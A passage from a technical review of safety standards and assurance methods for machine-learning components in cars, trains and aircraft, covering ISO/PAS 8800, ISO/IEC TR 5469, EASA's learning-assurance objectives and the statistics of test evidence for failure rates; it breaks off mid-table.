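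The example stops after one pass through the lifecycle. It does not include integrating the detector into a car, validating it there or monitoring it after release, and Hawkins assumes that other work covers hardware faults. Hawkins describes the argument as compelling, but the only test result in the document is the curve for haze. The example supports the claim that AMLAS fits into ISO/PAS 8800 better than it supports the claim that following ISO/PAS 8800 produces a convincing safety case.

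### The developer chooses the thresholds

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no thresholds for evidence. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low residual risk. The specification instead gives principles for the argument that each project has to make. It has sections on quantitative targets and threshold design, and an annex on performance metrics, but the developer has to choose and defend the values. The requirements that Hawkins lists use words such as "sufficient" and "adequately" to describe amounts of evidence or protection.

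ISO's reason is only partly convincing. A tyre-noise component and a pedestrian detector need different error limits, but ISO 26262 already sets numerical targets for random hardware failures across very different functions by tying them to the ASIL. A committee could do the same for model errors if it knew which error rates were acceptable at each level, but nobody has yet shown what those rates are.

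*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a more serious criticism. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already broken down the risk criterion for the whole vehicle into error rates and probabilities, and assigned them to the AI component under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The paper says this has not been done for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request.

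The stop-sign example supports the criticism, since the missing number of signs per 1,000 miles should come from the encompassing system. Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 provides a general way to derive an error rate for a model, but ISO/PAS 8800 takes such figures as an input. A developer could follow all three standards and still have no sound basis for the detector's permitted error rate.

### What the committee took from earlier research

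The draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 has a more detailed list of contents than the published edition, and many of its topics come from the research of the previous seven years:

- One annex goes through Parts 4 and 6 of ISO 26262 and adapts them to machine learning, as Salay and Czarnecki did for Part 6.
- Another contains an argument pattern for supervised learning. It marks points that need a confidence argument, with one example each for an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence. Burton and colleagues had used the same idea.
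- A third explains how to identify software units inside a neural network, which takes up a question from the Swedish workshops of 2017.
- The suggested measures include redundancy, monitoring for unfamiliar inputs, and checks of whether a model uses the right features.

The closest relative is still AMLAS, which explains how easily Hawkins could reuse its stop-sign detector.

Salay and Czarnecki proposed requiring teams to avoid learned models where possible, and Adler and Klaes proposed something similar. The requirements that Hawkins lists leave this out. They include a justification that the chosen AI technology can do the job, but not that the job needs AI. This omission matters because a team that can replace the model with a conventional program avoids the hardest part of the safety case.

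ISO also did not follow the early advice against end-to-end learning, since the specification is not restricted to particular AI methods. It put the suggested measures in an informative annex instead of making them compulsory, so a developer can choose among them but has to argue that the choice is effective.

### Early applications

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates how much charge remains in a car's battery, which makes it a useful test of the claim that the specification is not only for perception. The first step is to decide where ISO 26262 still applies and where developers need to adapt it with ISO/PAS 8800. The AI system and its models fall under ISO/PAS 8800. The paper leaves out ISO 21448 on the grounds that the other two are enough for a system without complex sensors.

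ISO/PAS 8800 suits large language models less well. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that the standard has only a few short sections on value alignment, which concerns whether a model acts on the intentions and values of the people it serves. The paper drafts a GSN argument about a car that steers too late because of a language model, and concludes that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for such models.

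It also raises the question of how to divide duties when a car maker deploys a model whose internals it cannot examine. Much of the lifecycle concerns data and training, so a company that buys a finished model would depend on the supplier for most of the evidence about them.

In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) told a European Space Agency conference that most of the specification's technical content is useful outside the car industry. They praised it for treating the safety of AI as a problem of its own instead of patching a conventional approach.

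### How TR 5469 sorts AI

Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, developers classify the AI by what it does in the system and by how well existing safety standards can handle it before they choose methods. The document is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

The usage level describes the role of the AI. In a car with emergency braking, the levels might look like this:

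| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions | A detector that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A model that diagnoses a dirty radar |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that makes automated decisions | A tool that helps to write the braking software |
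| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that makes no automated decisions | A tool that helps to write the radar diagnosis |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A driving model that affects how often emergency braking has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A voice assistant that runs in a separate part of the computer |

ISO/PAS 8800 covers uses that correspond to levels A1, A2 and C. The generative model that generated rain for the stop-sign detector would be at level B, which is consistent with the lack of guidance for it.

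The second axis is the technology class:

- **Class I:** Developers can build and review the AI with existing functional safety standards. An example is a simple linear function whose parameters an engineer has set by hand. The C++ libraries that run a neural network also belong here, even if the network does not.
- **Class II:** Existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra methods that achieve the necessary properties. TR 5469 gives the example of an industrial mobile robot that uses a neural network to judge distances.
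- **Class III:** Existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows a suitable set of extra methods. A likely candidate is an end-to-end driving network that makes safety decisions from raw camera images.

At levels A1 to C, developers can apply existing standards to Class I but need additional requirements for Class II. According to TR 5469, no appropriate methods are known for Class III. Models used at these levels must finish learning before they go into service. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes, and models may continue to learn in service.

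The distinction between levels C and D matters when developers want to run a machine with a Class III model and add a conventional safety function that stops the machine. If the safety function fails once in 10,000 demands and the old controller triggers it once a year, it fails about once in 10,000 years. If the learned controller triggers it every day, the same safety function fails about once in 27 years. This kind of effect puts the model at level C. To reach level D, developers have to show that the model is separated from the safety function, and its behaviour controlled, well enough to have no effect on it.

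### A mobile robot in Class II

Cameras around the mobile robot send images to a neural network, which produces a depth image showing distances. Ordinary software turns this into a 3D view, checks it for a safety violation and stops the motor if necessary. The network is at level A1, and existing standards cover the other parts.

TR 5469 lists the properties the network needs, such as robustness and verifiability, and relates them to three stages: acquiring data, learning from data and human knowledge, and producing outputs. Developers then ask detailed questions about each property, find methods to answer them, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. They must also make an overall argument, for example in an assurance case, that these criteria agree with a general principle for acceptable risk.

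One question about verifiability is how to determine when verification is complete. The suggested criteria are test plans, an analysis of what could go wrong in the process, and a stopping rule set in advance, but the Bureau of Indian Standards' text does not propose a stopping rule. The text assigns the robot to Class II because methods are available for every property.

This makes the boundary between Class II and Class III somewhat imprecise. A developer can name a method for each property without showing that the methods together reduce the risk enough. Two assessors could put the same pedestrian detector in different classes, and their decision would determine whether it may be used in a safety function.

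Even deciding between Class I and Class II takes judgement. TR 5469 allows developers to treat a learned model as Class I if they can analyse its parameters and turn the result into validated engineering knowledge. The tyre-noise component comes close to meeting this condition, because experts could inspect its prototypes. But its developers still needed several additions to the ISO 26262 process, so it probably belongs in Class II.

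### What follows for IEC 61508

One annex interprets the technique tables in the software part of IEC 61508 for AI. Of the 27 entries on software architecture, it rejects only stateless design, in which software keeps no memory of earlier events, and leaves two others to a review of IEC 61508. This looks far better for AI than Salay and colleagues' finding that about 40% of ISO 26262's unit-level techniques do not apply to machine learning.

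The two results are not really comparable, because the annex is meant for Class I elements and many of its positive answers concern the code around the model. According to the annex, coding standards can be applied to software libraries but are very difficult to apply to the models themselves, and formal verification is hardly possible for a whole AI system.

Another annex describes measures for the data at three levels of strictness, taken from earlier guidance on machine learning quality. At the middle level, the data should in principle cover every pair of values of the most relevant risk factors. At the highest level, developers set a standard for each risk and may require every combination of three values. The stop-sign table has 183 pairs and 847 triples, both much easier to cover than all 1,728 full combinations. These are among the few measurable rules in either document. But the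 annex does not link its three levels to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, so developers still have to decide which rule applies.

The classification will probably matter more with the third edition of IEC 61508, because the draft has three classes of AI software that closely resemble those of TR 5469. An assessor's choice between Class II and Class III would then have consequences under IEC 61508 itself.

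### Successors in preparation

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is the successor to TR 5469. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements, which a technical report cannot. BSI's stated reason for the project is that existing cross-industry safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI hard for companies to adopt. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for Part 1, says developers should use the requirements alongside the applicable functional safety standards.

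Work on the specification, which has several parts, has been slow. On 6 May 2024, ISO/IEC deleted the original project and registered a new one for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which contains the requirements. The examples are in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. DIRA's *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard*, an announcement for a webinar on changes since 2025, still calls the specification upcoming. If the new IEC 61508 is published first, developers of Class II systems may have to wait for the extra requirements that its draft leaves to a separate technical specification.

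Kindermann (2025), a working group participant who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* for a safety mailing list just before the group met in Sydney. Kindermann has seen people put data into a system and cheer when it behaves nicely, and would ask them about requirements, configuration management and solid proof that the concept is valid. Others argue for light rules where AI provides only a small reduction in risk.

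Kindermann also thinks that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to justify the risk, but that engineers may one day have to explain why they did not use it. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2025) are less hopeful about the standards, and titled their investigation of TR 5469 *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*.

ISO has also started to replace ISO/PAS 8800 with a series of International Standards. It registered the first two parts on 7 October 2026, so both are at an early stage. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements that do not depend on the type of AI or its application. A separate technical report will add worked examples. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists it as a project begun in June 2026.

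Later parts of the series will give more detailed requirements for particular methods, including machine learning. Part 2 is therefore unlikely to set an error rate for a detector, and developers will have to keep deriving their own until the later parts exist.

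## Rail and aviation: assurance under other standards

Railways and aviation have no published counterpart to ISO/PAS 8800. Siemens engineers working on a driverless train therefore designed their own safety argument, which starts from a list of known problems with learned models. Europe's aviation regulator has instead listed objectives for developers to meet, as aviation already does for ordinary software.

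### A train with nobody watching the track

*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes the results of safe.trAIn, a German research project on a driverless regional train. People, animals and fallen trees can end up on an ordinary railway line, and the train has to detect them in time. Zeller and Schnitzer say traditional automation cannot do this alone, so the train uses ML components.

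*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, points out that the task differs somewhat from a car's. The system has to determine whether an object is on the train's own track, since a person waiting on a platform is no reason to stop. It also has to detect objects from farther away. A train that travels at 120 km/h and brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 560 metres to stop. With the camera from the earlier examples, an adult at that distance is 3 pixels tall, compared with 35 pixels at 50 metres, so the train would need a longer lens or other sensors.

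The project worked within the European railway standards. EN 50126 describes the lifecycle for safety and reliability, EN 50129 covers safety cases, and EN 50716 covers software. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, EN 50126 does not yet address the development of learned models, and an annex to EN 50716 describes the challenges of AI only in general terms.

The project therefore combined the EN 50126 lifecycle with one for data and machine learning, which draws partly on AMLAS. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), an earlier paper from the project, argues that such functions have to be developed, verified and assessed for safety continuously. An automated pipeline runs many of the tests and adds the results to the safety case as evidence. An independent assessor has to accept the safety case before the train enters service, and monitoring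 continues after that.

### Linking 22 concerns to evidence

The safety case argues that the developers have sufficiently mitigated every relevant "AI safety concern", meaning an underlying problem specific to AI that could make the system less safe. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, describe the method:

1. Experts in AI, safety and railways choose the concerns that apply. Problems with synthetic data, for example, matter only if the team uses synthetic data.
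2. They break each concern down into goals for this particular train. "Lack of robustness" becomes a set of goals about conditions such as bad weather or dust on the lens.
3. For each goal, they write verifiable requirements, which must have a yes-or-no answer.
4. They apply metrics and countermeasures in the appropriate phase of development until every answer is yes.

For the train, the project listed 22 concerns, mostly from earlier research.

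| Concern | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the ODD | A documented process for defining and maintaining it |
| Inaccurate labels, insufficient data | Data quality metrics, some of which experts have to interpret |
| Poor design choices | Written reasons and reviews |
| Lack of robustness | Robustness tests on the trained model |
| Hardware problems | Tests on the target hardware, including response time |
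| Problems with operational data | Runs on a test track, or in the background on trains in normal service |
| Gap between synthetic and real data | Not shown: the project had a theoretical argument but could not demonstrate it |
| Unreliability in rare cases | Not shown: this needs ways to find the rare cases and to recognise unfamiliar scenes |
| Uncertainty | Not addressed in the project |
| Data drift (changes in the inputs over time) | Not shown: methods exist, but the project did not apply them |

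Zeller and Schnitzer name suitable methods for 17 of the 22 concerns, including the first six in the table, but publish no test results. The last four in the table remain open. These probably matter most for a failure rate, because they affect how the detector performs on inputs that differ from its development data.

They consider the remaining concern, concept drift, irrelevant because obstacles such as people will not change much during a train's lifetime. But a regional train can stay in service for decades, and electric scooters became common within a few years. The project would have to address new obstacles like these under data drift, one of the open concerns.

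### Ten requirements for finding the track

Schnitzer and colleagues work through three of the concerns for one component, the track detector, which marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. They derive ten verifiable requirements.

One person labelling images might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track, so the requirements include written guidelines, a test for the labellers and a human check of more than *x*% of the labels. The team also trains the same network twice, once with accurate labels and once with deliberately inaccurate ones. The difference between the two scores on accurately labelled test images must stay below a threshold.

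For synthetic data, the detector must score about equally well on real and synthetic images, and its neurons must respond similarly to both. The second requirement exists because the scores depend heavily on which images the team compares.

The robustness requirements exclude deliberate attacks, which were judged very unlikely in the risk analysis. The detector must reach a minimum score in each natural condition that the ODD specifies. Real images covering all these conditions are scarce, so engineers simulate the conditions, for example by changing the brightness and contrast of real images. They must then show that the altered images are realistic, which the project could not do for synthetic data in general. Robustness is one of the 17 concerns with suitable methods, but part of its evidence depends on the realism of synthetic data, a concern that is still open.

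The score is intersection over union, the measure of overlap from the stop-sign example. It is a poor guide to safety here because distant track takes up very little of an image. On flat, straight track that comes into view 10 metres ahead of the camera, everything beyond 100 metres makes up only 1% of the track's pixels. A detector that found none of the track beyond 100 metres could still score 0.99, although the train needs several hundred metres to stop. Separate scores for different distances would reveal this failure.

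Seven of the ten requirements need a threshold, and all seven thresholds are written as letters in place of numbers. Schnitzer and colleagues want a team of safety, AI and railway experts to choose the values. They warn that fixed thresholds can give false confidence, because it may be unclear how a component's score affects the safety of the whole train. Zeller and Schnitzer report that defining verifiable requirements remains difficult and depends on expert judgement.

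Another lesson from the project concerns completeness. Zeller and Schnitzer criticise SMIRK's safety case for being huge even though its ODD is very restricted, and say it is unclear whether the case is complete. Their own approach has the same problem. They accept that lists of concerns may be incomplete and advise developers to extend them, though a list at least gives reviewers something definite to add to.

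Neither paper sets a limit on how often the train may miss an obstacle, so there is no quantitative safety requirement for the evidence to meet. This is partly deliberate, because Schnitzer and colleagues focus their method on systematic problems rather than those that engineers model with probabilities.

The freight-train study does work towards a probability, using redundant detection channels and relying on their errors being independent. Two independent channels that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 would both miss only one in a million. But if one obstacle in 10,000 is something neither channel can recognise, such as a dark object at night, they will both miss at least one in 10,000. A safety case would need evidence about these shared errors to justify multiplying the two rates.

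### Aviation's assurance objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers AI that assists people or works with them as part of a team. EASA says the guidance is not yet definitive, but companies can use it to prepare for certification until formal rules exist.

The central idea is learning assurance, which aims to show that a model behaves as intended and will perform well enough on new inputs. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* attributes the framework to a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss AI start-up. The four main groups contain 46 numbered objectives, covering requirements, data, learning and implementation. For many of them, EASA describes the evidence it expects to accept.

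How much a developer has to do depends on how critical the component is. Aviation software has a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. For a less critical model, EASA may accept some overlap between the training and test data. If a new safety assessment moves a component from level D to level C, the developer has to work out which additional objectives apply and meet them.

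In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI tools. A tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output. If a company relies on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. This rule is useful for cases like the synthetic rain in BSI's example, where ISO/PAS 8800 offers no specific guidance.

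### The W-shaped process

EASA draws the development process as a W instead of a V because the developer verifies the model twice, once after training and again after converting it for the aircraft's computer. Conventional methods still cover the top of the W, where engineers write and verify the requirements for the whole component.

**Requirements.** The developer starts with the requirements that the larger system places on the component and describes the component's ODD as a set of parameters with ranges. For the camera, the parameters might include altitude, time of day, brightness and blur from vibration. The ranges can be narrower than those for the larger system, for instance if the model works well enough only in light rain. When later steps produce new requirements, the developer must pass them back to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment.

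**Data management.** The developer collects and labels images, then divides them into training and validation sets for developing the model and a test set for verifying it. Each set must be complete and representative. To check completeness, the developer can divide the ODD into boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and count the images in each box. To check representativeness, the developer can use statistical tests to compare the distribution of a property such as image brightness with the distribution expected in service.

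These two demands can conflict, as with the pedestrians at dusk, because adding enough foggy landings to make the set complete also makes it less representative. EASA refers to MLEAP, a European research project that found developers have to assess completeness case by case, usually with a lot of expert judgement.

For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the other two sets. This rule alone is weak for video, because successive frames of the same landing are separate data points but nearly identical pictures.

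Before training, the developer records the type of model, the loss function, and the levels of performance, stability and robustness it has chosen as acceptable. The developer must also provide a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the model could perform in service than in development. After training, the developer documents the results and any later change that might affect the model's behaviour, such as pruning, which removes parts of the network. EASA does not accept models that continue to learn in service.

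**Verification of the trained model.** The developer measures performance on the test set and checks each requirement. Stability means both that training again on slightly different data should produce a similar model and that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, should not change the output much. Robustness tests add snow, fog, inputs from outside the ODD and inputs designed to mislead the model. As in AMLAS, a developer who goes back to an earlier step may need a new test set.

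The expected evidence includes an evaluation that covers "all pairs of ODD parameters". This is a reasonable compromise, but the wording is ambiguous, and a developer and an auditor could easily interpret it differently. The stop-sign table, for example, has six features, which make 15 pairs of features but 183 pairs of values.

During implementation, the developer freezes the model, removes the parts that only training needs, and converts the rest into a form that the aircraft's computer can run. Changes that affect the model's behaviour must go back to the learning steps, but these changes are not always easy to identify. EASA lists the choice of a fixed-point number format among the changes allowed during implementation but gives quantisation as an example of a change that may affect behaviour, although both usually mean storing the model's numbers less precisely. EASA also notes that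 existing hardware guidance does not cover some properties of graphics processors, which many neural networks run on.

**Verification on the target hardware.** The developer repeats the performance, stability and robustness tests on the converted model and explains any differences. The developer then runs tests on the target computer, and again with the component connected to the rest of its subsystem, including the sensors. AMLAS has a similar check at deployment, but EASA describes it in more detail and treats the converted model almost as a new product. To meet a final set of objectives, the developer confirms that all the earlier verification is complete and correct.

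### A landing system and its generalisation bound

The generalisation bound is the objective closest to a failure rate. EASA defines the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in service. One classical result limits this gap as follows:

gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit does not hold. The VC dimension, *d*, measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of examples that a model of that type could fit under every possible assignment of two labels.

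With invented but realistic numbers and δ set to 5%, the formula works well for a simple model and badly for a neural network.

| Type of model | VC dimension | Training examples | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model with a few features | 10 | 100,000 | 3.2 percentage points |
| Neural network | 1 million | 10 million | 55 percentage points |
| Neural network | 1 million | 124 billion | 1 percentage point |

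The second row is useless as a guarantee, and nobody can label 124 billion images of runways.

A published aviation example led to the same conclusion. EASA's 2020 joint study with Daedalean provided the concept paper's use case on visual landing guidance. Based on that study, EASA reports that the bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too large unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. The result is valuable because it shows that developers cannot yet meet this objective for such a system with the classical method. EASA does not rule out sharper bounds in the near future.

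In the meantime, EASA suggests deriving a bound from a large test set, which avoids the problem of model complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent test images are enough for a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence. If the model fails to find the runway in 0.1% of those images, the developer can claim that it will fail in at most 1.1% of images in service.

Test images give a reliable estimate of the error rate only if they are a random sample of what the camera will see. Thousands of frames from a few hundred landings are not independent, and adding extra images of fog or snow changes the mix of conditions. The developer would probably need one test set for finding weaknesses and another for estimating the error rate.

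### The joint standard and EASA's rules in late 2026

Industry is writing its own standard for learned models in aircraft and ground systems. SAE International, a US engineering standards body, will publish it as ARP6983, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, will publish it as ED-324. The two bodies formed a joint committee in 2019, and SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out the problems the standard would have to solve.

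EUROCAE invited comments on a draft of ED-324 in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At the time, the committee expected to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Separate documents with supporting information and use cases have a target of June 2027, so developers may have to wait until six months after the standard for worked examples.

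EASA is writing binding rules under task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, link it to the requirements of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025 and contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA expects to maintain the current level of safety.

Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but EASA had not done so by September.

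In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit rules and knowledge, and advanced automation that may run with no person present. Comments closed on 12 August.

### Objectives or an argument?

EASA's objectives are easier to audit than a free-form safety case. For example, one requires the developer to evaluate the trained model on the test set and document the result, and an auditor can quickly check whether the developer has done so. But as worded, this objective is met even if the result is bad. Other objectives require the model to reach certain levels, but the developer chooses those levels, so the auditor still has to judge whether they are strict enough.

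A list of objectives also doesn't explain why meeting them all would make the model safe enough. Adler and Klaes made the same point about older standards, whose tables contain an argument that nobody has written down. The train's safety case states its main inference, that obstacle detection is safe enough if the developers have mitigated every concern. A critic can challenge this inference by naming a 23rd concern or pointing to the four that lack evidence.

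The two forms are compatible, and the Siemens method already partly combines them. Its requirements have yes-or-no answers, and Schnitzer and colleagues arrange them in a table, following the example of IEC 61508. An aircraft developer could also use EASA's objectives as sub-claims in a safety case and add a confidence argument for each. This would take more work, but it would show an auditor why the developer considers a test set or threshold sufficient.

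Neither form gives a failure rate for the learned model. The train's safety case has no target and no published measurements. EASA comes closer, because it asks developers to measure the model's error, bound how much worse it could be in service, and pass the measured performance to the safety assessment. But this error is a share of images, while a safety assessment needs a rate per landing or per flight hour. For large aeroplanes, regulators expect catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. A guarantee that the camera fails to find the runway in at most 1.1% of images helps meet such a target only if the rest of the system can catch nearly all of these errors, including long runs of them during a single landing.

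## What a quantitative acceptance criterion requires

Developers of large aeroplanes at least have a figure to work towards. Connecting such a figure to test results for a learned model is harder, and Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, offers an explanation for the lack of progress. Safety engineers had published processes and argument structures without detailed criteria for the evidence used in them. Machine learning researchers had published metrics for individual properties, such as robustness, without showing that good scores would together amount to an acceptable level of safety.

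Later work mostly supports this diagnosis. Burton's slides for a 2023 seminar, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, still list target values for common ML metrics as an open research question. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the thresholds to each developer. The choice of precise metrics is still an open question for AMLAS, and SMIRK's numerical limits do not come from an acceptable number of collisions.

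### Burton's acceptance condition

No realistic detector will fulfil its safety contract for every input, so Burton instead sets a minimum for the probability that the output meets the guarantees (G) when the input meets the assumptions (A):

(Σ P(i) over inputs that meet A and whose outputs meet G) / (Σ P(i) over all inputs that meet A) ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability that the system will encounter input *i* in its ODD. AC is the acceptance criterion, which Burton expresses as a minimum probability of success, so a permitted failure probability of 1 in 1,000 means an AC of 0.999.

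The weights P(i) make the condition hard to check. Suppose a detector fails in 0.01% of ordinary encounters with pedestrians, but in 5% of encounters with people carrying furniture. In a district where one pedestrian in 1,000 carries furniture, the overall failure probability is 0.015%. In a district where one in 100 does, it is 0.06%. With a limit of 0.03%, the detector passes in the first district and fails in the second. Engineers can estimate these weights only for groups they have thought of. Burton concludes that nobody can ever characterise the input distribution perfectly for something as complex as automated driving.

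Developers therefore use a measured failure rate as a proxy:

λ = (samples that meet A but whose outputs violate G) / (samples that meet A)

The condition then becomes 1 − λ ≥ AC. Every sample counts equally, which Burton describes as assuming that all inputs are equally likely. Equal weighting is acceptable if the team draws its samples at random from the traffic the car will meet, because common situations then appear more often in the sample. It is misleading for a test set with extra difficult cases, like the earlier one with many pedestrians at dusk.

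The formula also does not define what counts as one input. Burton's example criterion is that the system correctly detects each pedestrian within the critical range "within any sequence of N images", with a detection rate high enough and a position error small enough to avoid collisions. Here an input has to be a whole sequence, because missing a pedestrian in one frame is not by itself a failure. Developers have to supply N and the other values.

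### How many tests are enough?

If the tests are independent and representative, a detector with failure probability *p* passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure probability of *p* or more with 95% confidence, the team needs enough consecutive passes to bring that probability down to 5%, which takes about 3/*p* tests.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
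|---|---|---|
| Failure probability below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| Failure probability below 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

A developer would be unwise to plan for only the minimum number of tests. A detector that fails once in 2,000 times has half the failure rate allowed in the first row, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. To have a good chance of passing, the developer needs a much better detector or a longer test that allows a few failures.

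Repeated attempts also weaken the result. A detector exactly at the limit passes the 3,000 tests by luck one time in 20. If a team trains ten such detectors and tests each on fresh data, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. An assessor could interpret the successful attempt only if the team reported all ten.

Three million independent tests take far longer than the 28 hours a camera needs to record three million frames at 30 frames a second. A pedestrian in view for three seconds appears in 90 nearly identical frames, which together count as little more than one independent test. If a car meets 100 pedestrians an hour, three million encounters take 30,000 hours of driving, and somebody has to establish who was actually present in each one. Even then, the encounters are not fully independent if the car drives the same streets every day and meets the same commuters.

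Burton argues that a lower target failure rate requires a more exact estimate. Simple pass rates do not work for learned models in traffic, because failures are not equally likely across the input space and the team cannot sample enough of it.

### Five misses in a row

Developers can seem to avoid these large numbers by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and the car is in danger only after five consecutive misses. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in all five given frames is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. A few thousand independent frames are enough to estimate the 5%, so developers seem to need very little testing to show a tiny failure probability.

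The result depends almost entirely on whether misses in successive frames are independent. The detector in the table below always misses 5% of frames overall, but a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely.

| Chance of a miss if the previous frame was a miss | Probability that five given frames are all misses |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 20% | 1 in 12,500 |
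| 50% | 1 in 320 |
| 80% | 1 in 49 |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 1 in 20 |

With a pedestrian constantly in view at 30 frames a second, the independent detector would miss the pedestrian in at least five consecutive frames about once every 31 hours. The detector in the 50% row would do so about 170 times an hour.

Correlation can also come from the pedestrian. If the detector always misses one person in 1,000, perhaps because of unusual clothing, the probability of five misses is at least 1 in 1,000, even if all its other misses are independent. Waiting for more frames helps when a detection flickers, but not when the detector misses the same person in every frame.

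Burton makes the same distinction without giving numbers. Later processing can filter out frequent errors if they are scattered over the input space, but consecutive errors are harder to detect. To check a limit on successive errors, the team has to count runs of misses in whole sequences. It then needs about 3 million encounters to support a claim of 1 in a million, so there is no longer any reduction in testing.

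### Four kinds of evidence

Burton does not expect a measured failure rate to be enough for most systems, and combines it with three other kinds of evidence. All four follow a causal chain in which limitations in the data or design cause an insufficiency in the model, a triggering condition exposes it, the model produces an error, and the error becomes a failure if nothing in the system compensates for it.

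The team measures the failure rate by testing the complete ML system, including any processing after the model, and counting violations of the contract. Only this kind of evidence addresses the criterion directly.

In the **analysis of insufficiencies**, the team examines how errors are distributed, which conditions trigger them, and how far small disturbances can change the output. For example, engineers might plot detection quality against pedestrian height and find several large figures that the detector recognises badly. If these turn out to be people on bicycles, the engineers have found a triggering condition they can test separately. Burton also includes heat maps and other ways of looking inside the network, but warns that these may not measure anything that leads to failures.

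**Operation-time measures** detect or compensate for errors while the system is running. The model can output an uncertainty estimate, a plausibility check can reject a detection of a pedestrian moving impossibly fast, or radar can detect a person the camera has missed. The car can also slow down in bad weather, which makes some errors rarer and others less harmful. Burton measures these safeguards by diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous model errors that they catch.

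If the evidence so far is unconvincing, the team can change the training data, the model or the architecture during design, or restrict where the system operates. It then has to repeat the measurements, because even a sensible change to the training data doesn't show that the failure rate has fallen.

Showing that a system meets its target through diagnostic coverage can take as many encounters as showing it directly. Suppose a system may miss at most one pedestrian in 100 million, and its camera misses one in 100,000. A radar check that catches 99.9% of the camera's misses would meet the target. But to show 99.9% coverage with 95% confidence, the team needs about 3,000 camera misses, all of which the radar catches. At one miss per 100,000 encounters, collecting them takes 300 million encounters, the same number the team would need to show the 1 in 100 million rate directly.

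The team can reduce this number by provoking misses, for example by deleting the camera's detections and checking whether the radar still finds the person. This tests the radar under ordinary conditions, but real misses may be concentrated in conditions that are also hard for radar, such as a child standing close to a metal fence. The radar's coverage of provoked misses would then be higher than its coverage of real ones. The safety case would need an argument that the provoked misses are representative of real misses.

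### The pedestrian failure table

Burton applies the causal model to pedestrian detection in a six-row table, excerpted from a larger analysis. The table resembles a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard method in which engineers list the ways a component can fail and the effects of each failure.

| Error | Underlying problem | Measure during design | Measure during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
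| Wrong class | Poor generalisation from an incomplete specification | Balanced training set | None |
| Wrong class | Confidence values that do not match the real chance of being right | Temperature scaling, which adjusts the confidence values | None |
| Missed pedestrian | Sensitivity to minor changes in the input | Training on deliberately disturbed images | Robustness certificates |
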